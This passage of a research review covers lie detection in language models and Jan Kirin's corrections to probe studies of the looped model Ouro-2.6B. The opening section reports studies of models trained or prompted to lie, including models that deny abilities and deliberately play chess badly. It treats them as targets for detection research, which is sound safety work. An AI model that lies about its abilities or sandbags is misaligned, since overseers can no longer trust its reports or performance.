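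The team fine-tuned the models to act as their own lie detectors by answering whether they had lied. For Google's Gemma 3 models, training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above the same models' score with a prompt alone. Combining more datasets did not help.

Detectors transferred between kinds of lying that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, and both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a role-playing model's beliefs may change with its character, in which case the labels are wrong and the detector learns to spot a change of context. These detectors adjusted the model's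 weights instead of reading its hidden states at one layer, so linear probes are not the only detectors that fail to transfer.

The study found better results for large models that were given only a transcript and a question. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without training for the task. Asking whether "the AI" in the transcript had lied worked better than asking the model about itself, which EleutherAI also found with one of its three suspect models. Some conversations were easy to judge because the system prompt told the model to lie.

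Qwen's near-perfect score also partly measures agreement with GPT-5, which reviewed every candidate lie with access to background information and changed about a quarter of the original labels. In the setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements, it changed 46 percent.

To check GPT-5's judgements, one person marked at most ten examples in each of seven categories. GPT-5 agreed with that person on 60 to 100 percent of them, depending on the category. With so few examples, eight agreements out of ten give a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 97 percent for the true rate.

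## One study's corrections over four versions: Kirin's looped model

Other researchers exposed many of the faults described so far, but Jan Kirin documents several of the same faults in earlier versions of Kirin's own two solo-authored papers on a looped language model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which reached its fourth version in November 2026, examines whether the model's hidden states can be used to predict that an answer will be right before the model outputs it. The first errors arose in an experiment on human preferences. Kirin has since repeated the measurements in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026).

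Both papers study Ouro-2.6B, a small open model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Each pass, or loop, produces hidden states that a probe can read.

### Two rows from every pair

The preference experiment used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which a person chose the better of two final replies. A linear probe took as input the difference Δ between the two replies' hidden states. Version 1 turned each pair into two rows, Δ and −Δ, with opposite labels, and split the rows at random.

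The probe outputs w·Δ with no constant term, so its output for −Δ is the exact negative. A probe that has fitted one row therefore also gets its mirror image right. The probe scored 84.5 percent, but 61.5 percent with a grouped split, which kept each row and its mirror image on the same side.

The same mistake pushed a second probe's score below chance. This probe labelled single replies as chosen or rejected, and 74 percent of its test replies had their partner in the training set. Partners share a whole conversation but have opposite labels, so the probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, which was wrong. It scored 21.75 percent, and Kirin took this as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. With a grouped split, the probe labelled 54.9 percent of replies correctly. When both probes ranked the same pairs, their scores differed by only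 0.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.7.

Kirin withdrew the evidence for comparison between replies. A linear probe could not have provided it anyway, because w·(h₁ − h₂) equals w·h₁ − w·h₂, which means the probe scores each reply separately and then subtracts.

The first corrections were also wrong, but their results were too low instead of too high. A rerun with a grouped split gave 51 percent accuracy, which looked like no signal, but it used only 800 training pairs for 8,192 features. With 32,000 pairs, the probe reached 56.5 percent. That was still too low, because the program cut off the end of long conversations, and the two members of a pair differ only at the end. This made the inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and in another 34 the full texts were already identical. All 649 pairs had a score of exactly zero, which the program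 counted as an error. Giving those ties half credit raised the accuracy to 60.6 percent.

### A scorer that preferred whatever came first

Kirin also trained a larger evaluator, a neural network whose score is positive when it predicts that the first of two replies is the preferred one. The replies were in random order in the training data, but the preferred reply always came first in the test. Version 1 reported an accuracy of 95.2 percent.

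In a repeat of the test, Kirin got 94.9 percent with the preferred reply first and 19.2 percent with it second. In 75.8 percent of pairs, the evaluator chose the first reply whichever one it was. Scoring both orders separates this habit from the evaluator's response to the replies themselves:

content part = ½ [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order part = ½ [s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

The order part averaged +1.26. Suppose the content part for some pair is −0.5, so the evaluator favours the reply that people rejected. With the preferred reply first, the score is 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76, which is positive, so the old test would have counted the pair as correct. The content part alone was right on 64.7 percent of pairs, compared with 52.9 percent for choosing the longer reply.

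Version 1 checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The two scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But a general preference for the first position would add a constant to every score and leave the correlation unchanged, so the check could not reveal it.

The bias also affected which version of the evaluator Kirin reported. These are the test accuracies after each of the five passes through the training data:

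| Training pass | Version 1's report | Both orders scored | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 95.2% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.2% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 62.4% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Kirin chose the evaluator with the highest accuracy, which was also the one with the strongest preference for the first position. Version 1 attributed a peak after the second pass to the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training, but the peak did not exist.

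### Item numbers on both sides of the split

In another experiment, small probes chose the best of several candidate answers to tasks in five areas, including coding, mathematics and logic. The stored data split was supposed to keep each task on one side, but 195 item numbers appeared on both. The share of correct choices fell from 0.669 to 0.631 in the first correction and is 0.627 in version 4 of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Random choice would give 0.282, so the overlap accounted for roughly a tenth of the apparent gain over chance.

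This leak did far less damage than the random split of preference pairs, but neither the code nor the score revealed it. A program that stops if the two sides share any item numbers would have caught it. Such a check would miss copies of a question that have different numbers, and it would raise a false alarm if two different questions had the same number.

### Answers stated before the cut

The study's main claim was that hidden states predict success before the answer exists. One test used artificial logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion follows from given statements. The prompt required the model to end with a line marked as its final answer. Earlier versions of the study gave the probe only the text before that marker and described this as a strict pre-answer cut.

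The marker shows where the model formally announces its answer, which may be well after it has written down the conclusion. In 56 percent of answers, the correct conclusion appeared before the cut. A probe on those answers could respond to the stated conclusion, so its success was not evidence of prediction.

The experiment had passed its other checks. No question appeared on both sides of the split, the AUROC with shuffled labels was 0.508, and an automatic check found no text from after the marker. Kirin then repeated the test on 510 new problems, with the procedure fixed in advance. Hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.095 (interval 0.038 to 0.157) over a baseline of answer length, token probabilities and whether the answer hit the token limit. This reproduced the earlier result, but the repeat used the same cut and so had the same flaw.

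### A cut that depended on the reference answer

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the program also excluded the reference value from the text, which was meant to make the procedure stricter. But the program had to search for that value to exclude it, so the position of the cut depended on the reference answer.

Suppose the reference answer is 42 and the program cuts each solution where "42" first appears. A correct solution loses everything from that point on. A wrong solution may never contain "42", in which case the program keeps all of it. The length of the remaining text therefore carries information about the label, even though the reference answer has been removed. A hidden state averaged over that text can carry the same information.

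A safe cut, such as one made after a fixed number of tokens, uses only information that would be available when the detector runs. Some models may still have stated their answer before the cut, so researchers also need to read the text they keep or search it automatically.

### Labels that reflected a token limit

On GSM8K, 60.6 percent of the answers were correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2 percent were correct, counting only answers from which a program could read a final result. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show that many answers were labeled wrong because the model ran out of tokens. A probe trained on these labels can succeed by predicting which solutions will run long.

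The cut and the limit undermine the study's former leading result. Earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reported that hidden states raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.731 to 0.797 (the interval for the gain was 0.021 to 0.112). The baseline included length and token probabilities, and length alone scored 0.687. Both faults can make length correlate with the label. Controlling for length removes some of their effect, but not the effect of other differences between unfinished and finished calculations.

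Unfinished answers also strongly affected a test of choosing among several attempts at the same problem. On 39 logic problems, each with both correct and incorrect attempts, a classifier on hidden states picked a correct attempt 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A surface baseline that used token counts, whether the final-answer marker was present and whether the attempt had hit the limit picked a correct attempt 35 times. In 26 of the problems, every attempt that reached a readable answer was correct, so avoiding unfinished attempts was enough to pick a correct one.

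### A baseline lost in compression

To measure what hidden states add, the logic experiment trained a classifier on 24,576 hidden-state values and four baseline features. It first compressed all 24,580 columns to 24 combinations by principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Four columns have little influence on those directions when the other columns number in the thousands and are related to each other. The four baseline features received 0.011 percent of the weight in the fitted score.

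The combined classifier was therefore effectively a hidden-state classifier, and both had an AUROC of 0.726. The baseline alone had an AUROC of 0.585. The reported gain of 0.141 was the difference between two standalone scores, although it appeared to measure how much the hidden states added to the baseline.

This error did not necessarily favour hidden states. The baseline was scored in a separate fit, where it kept its full weight, and a combined classifier that used the four features properly might have scored higher than 0.726. But joint compression would also hide the opposite case, in which the baseline features are so good that hidden states add little. Researchers can avoid the problem by compressing only the hidden states and then adding the baseline features, or by combining finished scores, as Li, Ma and Wang did.

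### The redesigned test

For version 4, Kirin redesigned the test and specified the analysis before the data existed. The new test compares the probe, which reads hidden states from early in the reasoning, with token confidence, a baseline built from the model's token probabilities.

| Question set | Baseline | AUROC gain from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| First | Token confidence | 0.243 |
| Second | Token confidence | 0.153 |
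| Second | Token confidence and question features | 0.053, interval includes zero |

The gains over token confidence are larger than the 0.095 from the earlier repeat on new problems, but the earlier baseline was stronger because it also included length and the token limit. The larger gains therefore don't show that correcting the errors strengthened the signal.

The last row matters most because it shows that about two thirds of the gain on the second set disappeared once the baseline could use properties of the question. Most of what the probe added to token confidence there was probably information about which questions are hard. The remaining gain of 0.053 may be real, but its interval includes zero, so the test does not establish it.

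### What survived

Question difficulty cannot explain the within-question result, because each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe ranked 74 percent of the 73 pairs correctly. If the pairs are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 63 to 83 percent. The interval should be somewhat wider if some pairs share a question, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

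Some information about the particular attempt therefore survived all the corrections. The visible text also carried this information, since classifiers that read only the text ranked the pairs about as well. The signal is also tied to when the model gives its answer. If right and wrong attempts tend to reach an answer at different times, a probe can use whether an attempt has already reached one at a given early point. This may help a system stop bad attempts early, but it is a weaker result than the original claim that the hidden states predict success before an answer exists.

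Version 4 leaves open whether hidden states add predictive information on GSM8K or on a second checkpoint, a differently trained version of the same model. In an earlier test with 900 new logic problems on one such checkpoint, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, hidden states added 0.042 in AUROC, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.104. Kirin had calculated beforehand that the test had an 82 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.095, the size seen on the first checkpoint. The interval includes both that gain and zero, so the result neither confirms an effect nor rules out one of that size. The test also used the old cut at the answer marker.

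### What a plan fixed in advance can do

A fixed plan removes one source of selection bias, because the researcher cannot pick the layer, baseline or test that gives the best result. It also helps when a result is close. In the preference study, Kirin compared a small network that read both replies together with one that scored each separately. Before fitting either, Kirin set a rule that the first network would count as better only if the whole confidence interval for its lead lay above zero. The lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so Kirin reported it as unresolved. Without the rule, Kirin could easily have called this a small advantage and revived the claim that preference is stored as a comparison.

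But following a plan can preserve a mistake in it. The repeat on 510 logic problems followed its plan, and the probe still received text in which the model had often stated the answer. The plan for the two networks listed the sizes and penalties to try, and in the main comparison tuning selected the smallest size and the strongest penalty on the list for both. Settings outside the list may work better, but the planned test did not include them.

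The redesigned test had a weakness in how it formed its cross-validation folds. Programs often balance folds by sorting questions, for example by number of answers, and assigning them to folds in turn. When many questions tie, their order is arbitrary, yet it affects which questions share a fold. Version 4 of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that its result depends on how these ties are ordered. Fixing the random seed in advance would make one arrangement repeatable, but that arrangement might still be unrepresentative. A better plan would specify many arrangements and report the average and spread of the results.

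The two papers separate planned checks from later ones, and the difference affects how much weight each can bear:

| Check | When Kirin decided on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early hidden states against token confidence | Before the data existed | Gains of 0.243 and 0.153 |
| Repeat on 510 logic problems | Before the new answers existed | Gain of 0.095, with the faulty cut |
| Reading two replies together or separately | After the linear results, before the first fit | Lead of 0.7 points, unresolved |
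| Scoring all five evaluators in both orders | After the errors came to light | No peak in accuracy |
| Adding unfinished attempts at the same problem to the first logic baseline | After publication | Interval for the gain now includes zero |
| Other orders for tied questions | After the plan was fixed | Result depends on the order |

A check added later supports a positive claim less strongly than one planned in advance, because the researcher could have tried several and kept the most favourable. It can still be strong evidence of an error. An evaluator that scores 94.9 percent in one order and 19.2 percent in the other is responding to the order, whether or not anyone planned the comparison.

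### One author and one model family

The corrections come from the same person who made the errors, and they cover only the errors that somebody looked for. An outside review of a draft of the preference paper found another error. Three of the four probe fits had stopped before finishing, and their results changed with the number of processor threads. Kirin refitted the probes, and the results are now the same with one thread or eight.

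In an earlier draft, Kirin reported that the preference evaluator scored about 95 percent on two fine-tuned versions of Ouro but only 24 percent on the original model, and inferred that fine-tuning had created the signal. When Kirin reran the evaluator on the original model, the score was also about 95 percent. No saved output explains the 24 percent figure, so Kirin could only retract the claim.

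Kirin has published code and individual results for the corrected preference study, so others can recalculate its scores. Repeating everything from the start is harder because Ouro-RLTT, the main checkpoint in the study of answers, is not public. The tests of whether hidden states predict success used one family of small models, so it is unknown whether the 74 percent would hold for a larger model or one with ordinary layers. Probes could rank candidate answers better than chance from the hidden states of two other models, one of them not looped, but ranking answers is a different task from predicting success.
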